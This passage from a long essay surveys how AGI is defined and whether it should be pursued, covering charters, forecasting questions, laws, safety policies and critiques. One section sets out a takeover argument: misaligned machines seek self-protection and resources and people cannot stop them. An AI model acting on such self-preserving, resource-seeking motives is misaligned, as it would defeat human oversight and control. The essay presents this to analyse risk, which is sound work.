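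This is equivalent to a steady chance of about 29% a year, since the probability of failing in both years would then be 0.71 × 0.71, or about one half. The number is exact, but nobody can observe it, so OpenAI would have to estimate it for a competitor whose unreleased models it cannot see. The estimate also depends on what "most economically valuable work" includes. Two forecasters who agree about everything a rival's models can do might still give it a 70% chance and a 10% chance if the first excludes physical work and the second includes it.

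The words "before we do" create another problem, because each company judges for itself who is ahead. Suppose two companies have both made this promise, and each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both have to stop and help the other if each thinks the other is ahead, but neither has to do anything if each thinks it is ahead itself. The second outcome is more likely, because companies know their own unreleased work best and would lose a great deal of money by stopping. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, so the company that the promise is supposed to bind decides whether each of its conditions has been met.

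It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. Index.vn compared the charter with the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 and found no mention of stepping aside in the newer document. The charter was still on the company's website in August.

### Questions that need an answer on a date

Forecasting sites need precise criteria because they score people's predictions, and someone has to decide whether the event happened. Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of general AI, which Sarma and colleagues call "weak" and "strong". Both require a single system to meet every condition.

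| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour test with expert-style questioning that may include images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
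| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

Forecasters have generally expected the weak version several years before the strong one. The model car requirement explains much of the gap, since a language model could meet the other three conditions and the question would still stay open until somebody connected it to a robot that could build the car. The rules matter less for the direction forecasts have moved. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for thresholds of this kind have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025, even where the rules include robotics.

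Exact rules can also measure the wrong thing. The weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in a system's training data, to keep the system from memorising answers. Any model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, so a strict judge could fail every leading model however good it was at mathematics. The question was meant to measure ability, but this rule partly measures how a developer collected its data.

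Even exact rules need someone to judge whether they have been met. The strong question can be resolved by a public demonstration, a vote by a small committee, or a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions, so a company's statement about its own system could be enough.

### Why laws and safety policies use other triggers

Forecasters can wait years for a ruling on whether AI has reached human level, but a safety rule has to apply before harm occurs. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon while still being useless at most jobs. Developers also need to know in advance whether a law covers them. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to watch for concrete signs, such as AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks or automate more than half of AI research.

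California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrow trigger. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can work out both numbers without a theory of intelligence. But computing power is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods can produce an equally capable model below the threshold. The law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

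Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act defines AGI. The European law comes closer, because it regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines as showing "significant generality" and performing a wide range of tasks competently. But the models behind ordinary chatbots meet that definition. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 did define AGI, as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person in its cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. Applying that definition would have required testing a machine's emotional behaviour, but Congress never passed the bill.

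Company policies also focus mostly on particular dangers. Anthropic's has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. It could say this and accept the consequences without claiming to have built AGI. But Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided it had been met. METR examined some of the company's internal data that month, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

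### A limit measured by predicting text

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

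The proposal needs a scale, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), gives a probability to every possible continuation. If the words that actually follow had probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, then

perplexity = (1/p<sub>1</sub> × 1/p<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>.

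Suppose a model gave the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The inverses of these probabilities multiply to 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Measuring it takes little computation, every company can calculate it on the same text, and it changes smoothly as models improve.

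However, perplexity is a strange way to measure how far AI exceeds people. In a 2022 experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it was still far behind them at nearly everything else. Perplexity might still help to compare models, but somebody would have to establish separately which score corresponds to which ability.

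Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. The last objection seems the most serious. This training can make a model much better at completing tasks but no better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models kept getting more powerful. A better harness would have the same effect.

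Constantin notes that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Replacing perplexity with a better measure would not settle those questions.

### Auditing a definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a procedure for exposing such gaps. The first part rates a definition as low, partial or high on five points: whether it supplies a usable test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies a standard or comparison group, and keeps a stable meaning over time. The second part records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise it. The procedure gives no total score, because a definition can be strong on one part and weak on the other, as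 when a biased judge applies a carefully built test.

The charter's definition gets "partial" on all five points. Aguilera Briones also uses the clause in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft as a case for the second part. Here is the audit, filled in from the published record.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition | OpenAI, then both companies in their contract | Both companies |
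| Who would gain from a declaration | OpenAI, at Microsoft's expense | The same, but with less at stake |
| Who certified it | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declared, a panel verified |
| Outside checks | None published | The panel, with no published members or criteria |
| Who could revise the terms | Both companies | Both companies |

Only the certification changed much. Aguilera Briones points out that the companies could renegotiate whenever the arrangement stopped suiting them, while the public never had a part in it. The audit does not infer bad motives from this, and someone who profits from a definition may still have written a good one.

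The ratings in the first part need more caution than the answers in the second, most of which are matters of record. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did all the scoring alone and says that nobody has yet tested whether independent scorers would agree. They might well not. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gets "high" for its comparison group, on the grounds that population norms specify what a well-educated adult can do, but the team published no scores from a sample of adults on its own battery. A second scorer could reasonably call that "partial". Chollet's definition gets "high" for having a usable test. The ARC-AGI puzzles are usable, but nobody can calculate the formula behind them.

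OpenAI and Anthropic both still certify themselves, but the audit shows differences between their safety policies that a general complaint about self-regulation would leave out. Aguilera Briones reports that OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its policy, with advice from an internal group, and that the company publishes its reasons for changing the policy. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants independent outside review.

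Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that regulate AI using thresholds set elsewhere. The 19 countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.1% of the world's investment in AI but produce 6.6% of the world's economic output. They have little say in the benchmarks and definitions that others adopt. If such a country wrote a foreign company's definition of AGI into its law, that company could change what the law covered by revising the definition.

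There is still a good case for shared definitions, because they let countries compare results and save small states the work of writing their own. Aguilera Briones accepts this, provided that each country keeps enough expertise to test an imported definition and the right to refuse later changes. A legislature can secure part of that right by copying a dated version of the definition into the statute, so that any revision needs a new vote.

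## Whether human-level AI should be a goal at all

The companies that argue about when AGI will have arrived agree that somebody should build it, but many researchers disagree. Some think human-level AI is a poor aim for a science, or that pursuing it leads engineers to build the wrong kind of machine. Others object to the values of the people who promote it, or believe that nobody could build it safely. These objections rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

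### What its pursuers hope for

People who pursue human-level AI mostly justify it by its uses. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, write that AGI could speed up scientific discovery, raise productivity and help solve some of humanity's most pressing problems. They expect it to bring universal assistants, teaching adapted to each pupil and powerful new scientific tools. They also give a reason unrelated to usefulness, calling a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities "a philosophical milestone". Such a system would be strong evidence for the Dartmouth conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.

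Demis Hassabis has long described DeepMind's plan as first solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. The assumption is that very different problems share one obstacle, a shortage of intelligence, so removing it once is better than working on each problem separately.

Nilsson gave an engineer's version of this argument in 2005. He proposed building a single "educable" system, with extensive built-in abilities, that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, instead of writing a special program for each. He said openly that the goal was automation. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as saying that human-level systems "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid".

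Whether one educable system is cheaper than many special programs depends on how many jobs people want done. Suppose, with invented figures, that each job needs its own special program costing $10 million, while an educable system costs $5 billion to build and $1 million to teach each job. For 100 jobs, the special programs would cost $1 billion and the educable system $5.1 billion. For 1,000 jobs, the special programs would cost $10 billion and the educable system $6 billion.

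The hope of scientific discoveries is a weaker argument for AGI than it first seems, because narrow systems can make discoveries too. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that researchers cite AlphaFold as an example of how a specialised system can speed up science. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Most scientific problems lack such data, and a general system might help most with those.

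### A poor guide for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI should not be the single distant aim that guides the whole field. They assume that a field should choose its goals for their scientific, engineering or social merit, and that people can judge that merit only if the goals are specific. They also assume that talk about AGI makes such judgments harder. They do not claim that AGI is impossible.

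They describe six traps. All six exist elsewhere in AI research, and their claim is that AGI makes each of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | News reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking which definition they rely on |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers who credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their visual context |
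| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about values as a purely technical one | Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goal wins, whatever its merit | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Papers that depend on "generality" and never define it |
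| Normalised exclusion | Other disciplines, and the people whom AI affects, have no say in the goals | The $100 billion profit threshold reported for OpenAI and Microsoft |

The trap of bad science includes confusing exploration with confirmation. Suppose a team tries a new training method on ten unrelated tests, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one lucky improvement is about 40%. An improvement found this way is worth following up as an exploratory result. But if the team then reports that it set out to bring AGI closer and succeeded, the result doesn't confirm that hypothesis, because the hypothesis is so vague that almost any pattern of results would have fitted it.

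Generality debt is the work left for later when people build AI without deciding what "general" means. The term is modeled on technical debt, the extra work programmers make for themselves later by taking a shortcut now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on data the system has not seen. Someone eventually has to choose among them, and the choice gets harder once a company has built its product.

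Their best evidence for the goal lottery is the history of neural networks. The field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems. Neural networks came back in the 2010s partly because chips that happened to suit them had become widely available. On exclusion, they observe that current work on AGI depends on computing power, and even the top research universities have a fraction of what the large companies use. Those companies therefore have an advantage in setting the goals for everyone.

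Instead of AGI, they want many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They propose supporting and benefiting human beings as the overarching goal if researchers insist on having one.

A defender of AGI can reply that other sciences have done well with vague aims. Medicine has pursued health for centuries without an agreed definition, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare intelligence with health, since both words carry judgments about what is desirable. This is a good reply to the charge of vagueness, but medical researchers rarely aim at health in general. They work on specific targets, such as raising the share of patients who are alive five years after a diagnosis, and there is no point at which medicine has achieved health. The comparison supports AGI as a distant aspiration, but not the idea that it will be achieved at some identifiable point.

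A second reply is that the shared aim has worked. It drew people into the field in 1956, and it later motivated DeepMind and OpenAI, which built much of today's technology. This is probably true, though we can't know whether another goal would have worked as well. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers working on machine translation, the kind of narrow problem the founders complained about.

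Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the response that better definitions would avoid the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of them. They accept that they cannot rule this response out, but they reject it for two reasons. People want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and the term "AGI" has cultural associations that feed hype however carefully it is defined. The objection about hype counts against the term more than the aim, because it would mostly not apply to a laboratory that tried to match the median adult on ten mental faculties and never mentioned AGI.

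The proposed alternative goal, that technology should benefit human beings, is at least as vague as AGI. Two people who agree on it may agree on nothing else. Its advantage is that nobody could mistake it for a technical specification, so people arguing over it would at least know they were arguing about values.

### A milestone nobody would notice

In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that nothing much would happen on the day a system met some definition of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and it quickly affected the war and world politics. They don't expect AGI to have such a clear moment of success or such rapid effects.

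Their main premise is that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and legislators have to write new rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, which was remarkable for how long it lasted. As a technology spreads, people also adapt by moving to tasks that nobody has automated yet.

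Narayanan and Kapoor add that a definition like the one in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world rather than a machine. They argue that society should not let AI systems run large experiments on people, so no AI can do a medical researcher's job, whatever its abilities. This argument seems hasty, because human researchers also need permission for such experiments, and we can still ask whether a system with the same permissions would do as well as they do. The Remote Labor Index already measures this roughly for some kinds of freelance work, and the measurement did not require the economy to change first.

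The events of September 2026 mostly support them. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced AGI, no law applied and no published contract term took effect. But an arbitrary line can matter if people have agreed in advance that it will. Under the terms in force from October 2025 to April 2026, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft.

The essay is less convincing as a reason not to pursue the goal, since people learn languages even though they don't become fluent on any particular day. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI might begin to improve itself without limit, which could bring sudden changes, and they want early-warning systems for that. They argue that definitions of AGI would not provide the warning, because a system could meet them without being able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting them.

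The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls its general outlook "normal technology" to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the label is compatible with transformative effects.

In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan were uncertain whether AI would transform the economy even in the long term. Their emphasis had shifted by November 2026, when they launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly the transformation happens. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every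 obstacle and people who treat today's institutions as fixed. They put some of the AI industry's fiercest critics in the first group, because those critics also think that everything depends on how fast capabilities grow.

Kapoor and colleagues again take their example from medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. Enthusiasts for superintelligence overlook the trials, while defenders of the status quo treat them as settling the matter. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster and still be safe. The question is sensible whether or not any laboratory aims at AGI, so their position is mainly about what everyone outside the laboratories should do.

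### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson accepts that AI could match people but thinks this is the wrong goal. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues from four premises. A machine that imitates people competes with them, while one that extends what they can do makes their work more valuable. People's share of income, and much of their political influence, depends on others needing their work. Doing new things creates more value in the long run than doing old things cheaply. And the incentives facing engineers, managers and governments currently favour imitation. The trap is that people who have lost their bargaining power can no longer insist on a share of the gains or a change of course.

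To support the premise about new things, Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated all the work of the time, such as making clay pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had a great deal of leisure but still no modern medicine, because automating every existing task does not add new ones.

To support the premise about incentives, he compares two businesses that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe tax on their profits, but the first also pays payroll taxes and its workers pay income tax, so the government collects far less from the second. Such a tax system rewards companies for choosing machines that don't need workers.

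However, a general system can imitate people or assist them. The same language model can draft a contract by itself or check a lawyer's draft. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a similar point about AI as a whole in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, writing that whether it turns out harmful or beneficial depends on choices people make today. Brynjolfsson would probably not object, since he wants to change some of those choices, including how taxes are set.

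The line between assisting and replacing workers is also blurred, because the same software can reduce or increase employment depending on demand. Suppose an agency employs ten translators and buys software that doubles what each can do, assisting them rather than imitating them. If clients want no more translation than before, the agency needs only five translators, and the other five are as redundant as if a machine had copied them. If lower prices triple the demand, the agency needs 15.

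Brynjolfsson's argument is stronger against using *human-level* as a measure of success than against general systems. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare a machine's work with a person's, so a developer gets credit for a system that finishes a project alone but not for one that makes a freelancer twice as good. Hayes and Ford criticized the Turing test for a related reason. Goldfeder and colleagues also consider imitating people "far too limited a goal", but their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, would still have machines learn to outperform people at anything important people can do. This alternative answers the objection about new tasks but makes the loss of bargaining power worse.

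The reply that general systems can do both also holds only while people can contribute something the machine can't. A system that beat the best expert at every task would leave very little for it to assist people with, apart from work in which being human is itself the advantage. So the better a system does by the strictest definitions of human-level AI, the less people can count on being able to use it as an aid.

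A policy brief from the Ash Center at Harvard urges researchers and funders to turn away from "centralized autonomous general intelligence" and towards technologies that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. These are good examples of what such technologies can do, but they are less helpful for working out how to redirect private investors, who fund AGI because they expect enormous returns and would not get those from a free encyclopedia.

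### The values behind the goal

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many people treat AGI as an obviously desirable goal. They attribute this to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to enhance human beings through technology, expect AI to bring a radical break in history, want intelligence to spread through space, or give great weight to the very distant future. Gebru and Torres claim that the movements inspired and funded much of the work on AGI, that their values descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that they retain the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes. They conclude that the pursuit of AGI harms marginalised groups and concentrates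 power, while its leaders talk about benefiting humanity.

Parts of the history are easy to confirm. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society, and Ben Goertzel, who spread the name AGI, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. But the goal is older than most of the bundle. McCarthy and Minsky wanted machines with every feature of intelligence decades before effective altruism existed. The movements also disagree about the goal. Some of the most determined opponents of AGI are Rationalists and effective altruists who expect it to kill everyone.

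An idea's origins do not settle its merit. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but medical researchers of every political persuasion use the statistical methods he developed. Likewise, whether AGI would cure diseases does not depend on what its first sponsors believed.

A definition's origins can still be a reason to look for blind spots in it. If a narrow group wrote the definitions, they may count the abilities that group admires and leave out the rest. Anyone can check each definition for this without tracing its history, as Rebecca Johnson did with the charter's "economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make much the same criticism in describing the trap of presumed neutrality, and it would hold even if every link to eugenics were false.

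Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on anyone's values. Engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, such as a bridge under its maximum load. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount the argument, nobody can test a system this way if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

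People can test a general system separately for each use, as hospitals and banks do with ordinary computers. This works for uses they have anticipated, but it gives much less assurance about a system that chooses its own next step, and the argument from danger starts from this limitation.

### Too dangerous to build

A report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) sets out that argument in roughly these steps.

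1. Developers may build machines that are more capable than people at nearly everything.
2. It is very hard to specify a machine's objectives correctly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that, including his food.
3. Such machines are therefore very likely to pursue objectives that differ from ours.
4. Almost any objective gives a machine reasons to protect itself and to acquire resources.
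5. People would be unable to stop it.

Alan Turing drew the conclusion in 1951: "We should have to expect the machines to take control."

The argument is about superintelligence, and a machine that merely equalled one person might be no harder to restrain than that person. But people who accept the argument tend to be wary of human-level AI too, because a system that reaches human level at its weakest ability will be far above it at others, its owners can copy it, and it might help build its successors.

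Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fifth step. They distinguish *capability*, which is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from *power*, which is its ability to change things around it. A model may be able to work out how to make a bank transfer, but it cannot make one without access to an account, and people decide how much access to give. The AI Snake Oil essay predicts that companies will have strong commercial reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, as they did with self-driving cars, and that regulators can reinforce those reasons.

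The distinction is sound, but it offers little reassurance about the goal as companies have defined it. OpenAI's charter defines the goal as building *highly autonomous* systems, which means giving them a good deal of power. Commercial pressure can also favor autonomy, because an employer who has to supervise every step of an agent's work saves little by using it and saves more with each check it removes.

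Others want a government ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The ban would not cover useful AI tools. Because both conditions must be met, a lack of public support could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied.

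Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, would draw the line lower. In *Keep the Future Human* he reads the A in AGI as "autonomous" and proposes that nobody combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent at one task, a self-driving car is autonomous, and a chatbot is general. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems that are strong in one or two of these respects, but that a system strong in all three would be hard to control, could replace people outright, and could do the research that leads to superintelligence. He would increase developers' legal duties with each strong property and cap computing power at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it.

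One objection is that if AGI would bring cures forward by ten years, a ban would cause the deaths of everyone those cures would have saved in that time. Aguirre answers that tools without all three properties could supply most of the benefits. The disagreement is then about how many of the benefits require all three. Developing a cure might require high intelligence and broad knowledge, but the only apparent reason it would require a system that works without supervision is that supervision is slow.

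Enforcement is a harder problem. The AI Snake Oil essay points out that secrets do not last because hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills and most work for private companies. It estimated that Chinese developers were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025. A ban in one country would then mostly change who reached human-level AI first. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they prefer to make society more resilient.

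Supporters of a ban reply that large computing centres are much easier to find than knowledge is. But a cap on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system would take 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today, and that the amount needed halves every year. The cap of 10<sup>27</sup> would block the system now but stop blocking it after three years. A government could lower the cap each year, but it would then catch more and more harmless systems. A fixed cap therefore delays dangerous systems, and the delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to solve the problem of control.

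### What a ban would have to define

A ban on a kind of AI needs a definition of it, just as a prize for building it would. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes its target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This specifies a comparison group, a threshold and a range of tasks, which is more than many definitions of AGI do. But it suits a ban poorly because, as with the strictest definitions of human-level AI, a dangerous system with enough weak spots would fall outside it. The prohibition also covers *development*, so a regulator would have to apply the definition to a system that does not exist yet and cannot be tested.

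No single threshold for human-level AI will suit both people who certify an achievement and people who enforce a ban, because they should worry about opposite mistakes. A judge who wrongly declares that a machine has reached the human level gives a company some undeserved publicity, but a regulator who wrongly decides that a machine has not reached a dangerous level may be unable to undo the mistake. A strict definition makes the judge's mistake less likely and the regulator's more likely.

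Aguirre's three properties each need a threshold too, and autonomy's is the hardest to set because autonomy depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. A model that only answers questions in a chat window becomes an agent when a customer adds a short program that keeps giving it the next step, and it is unclear whether the developer or the customer has broken the rule. The cap on computing avoids this difficulty because anyone can count operations, but it measures none of the three properties. OpenAI's proposed limit based on perplexity similarly gives up relevance for precision.

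This problem does not rule out a ban on superintelligence. The treaty banning chemical weapons defines them broadly, as toxic chemicals held for purposes the treaty does not permit, and lists particular substances for inspectors to check. A superintelligence ban could likewise state its aim in general terms and list measurable triggers, which governments would update.

Some of the objections to human-level AI are hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks AGI is too confused an idea to guide research will find it hard to argue that a legislature should outlaw it, at least under that name. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no critical point at which people lose control, a ban has no natural place to begin.

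### What researchers say

AAAI's survey for its 2025 report came closest to asking researchers about the goal itself. It had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots and other embodied AI. The results on AGI therefore probably come from well under 475 people, and from the ones most interested in the subject.

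When asked what they would prioritise, 77% of respondents chose designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% chose "the direct pursuit of AGI". The two options don't exclude each other, since a researcher could want to reach AGI through systems that are acceptably safe. Hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, so choosing the first option doesn't show that someone opposes the goal.

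The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents also opposed halting AGI research until there is a way to control such systems fully. This figure is ambiguous because the majority includes people who think a halt would be unenforceable, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, and some of them might welcome one that worked. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% opposed a halt and also declined to put AGI first (77 + 70 − 100). In addition, 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops.

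Journalists most often quoted the finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That was a forecast, not a view about what anyone should do, and it is now old. When respondents made it, leading models could solve only a few per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and models have since solved nearly all of them.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues published a larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in March 2026, a year after AAAI, but they had collected the responses in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey gave no definition of AGI, so the 51% may have had quite different things in mind. The researchers reported no question on whether anyone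 should pursue AGI. The closest question was whether AI in general should be developed as quickly as possible, to which four in ten said no and 29% said yes, according to Tech Brew (2025).

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what single thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a normal technology. The result is weak evidence about the argument from danger, because each researcher could give only one answer. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten but worried more about the fraud already happening would not be counted in the 3%.

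The researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as fast as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%). If AGI is inevitable, refusing to build it mostly just leaves the work to others. But most of the researchers who called it inevitable work on AI themselves, so whether they are right depends partly on what they choose to work on.
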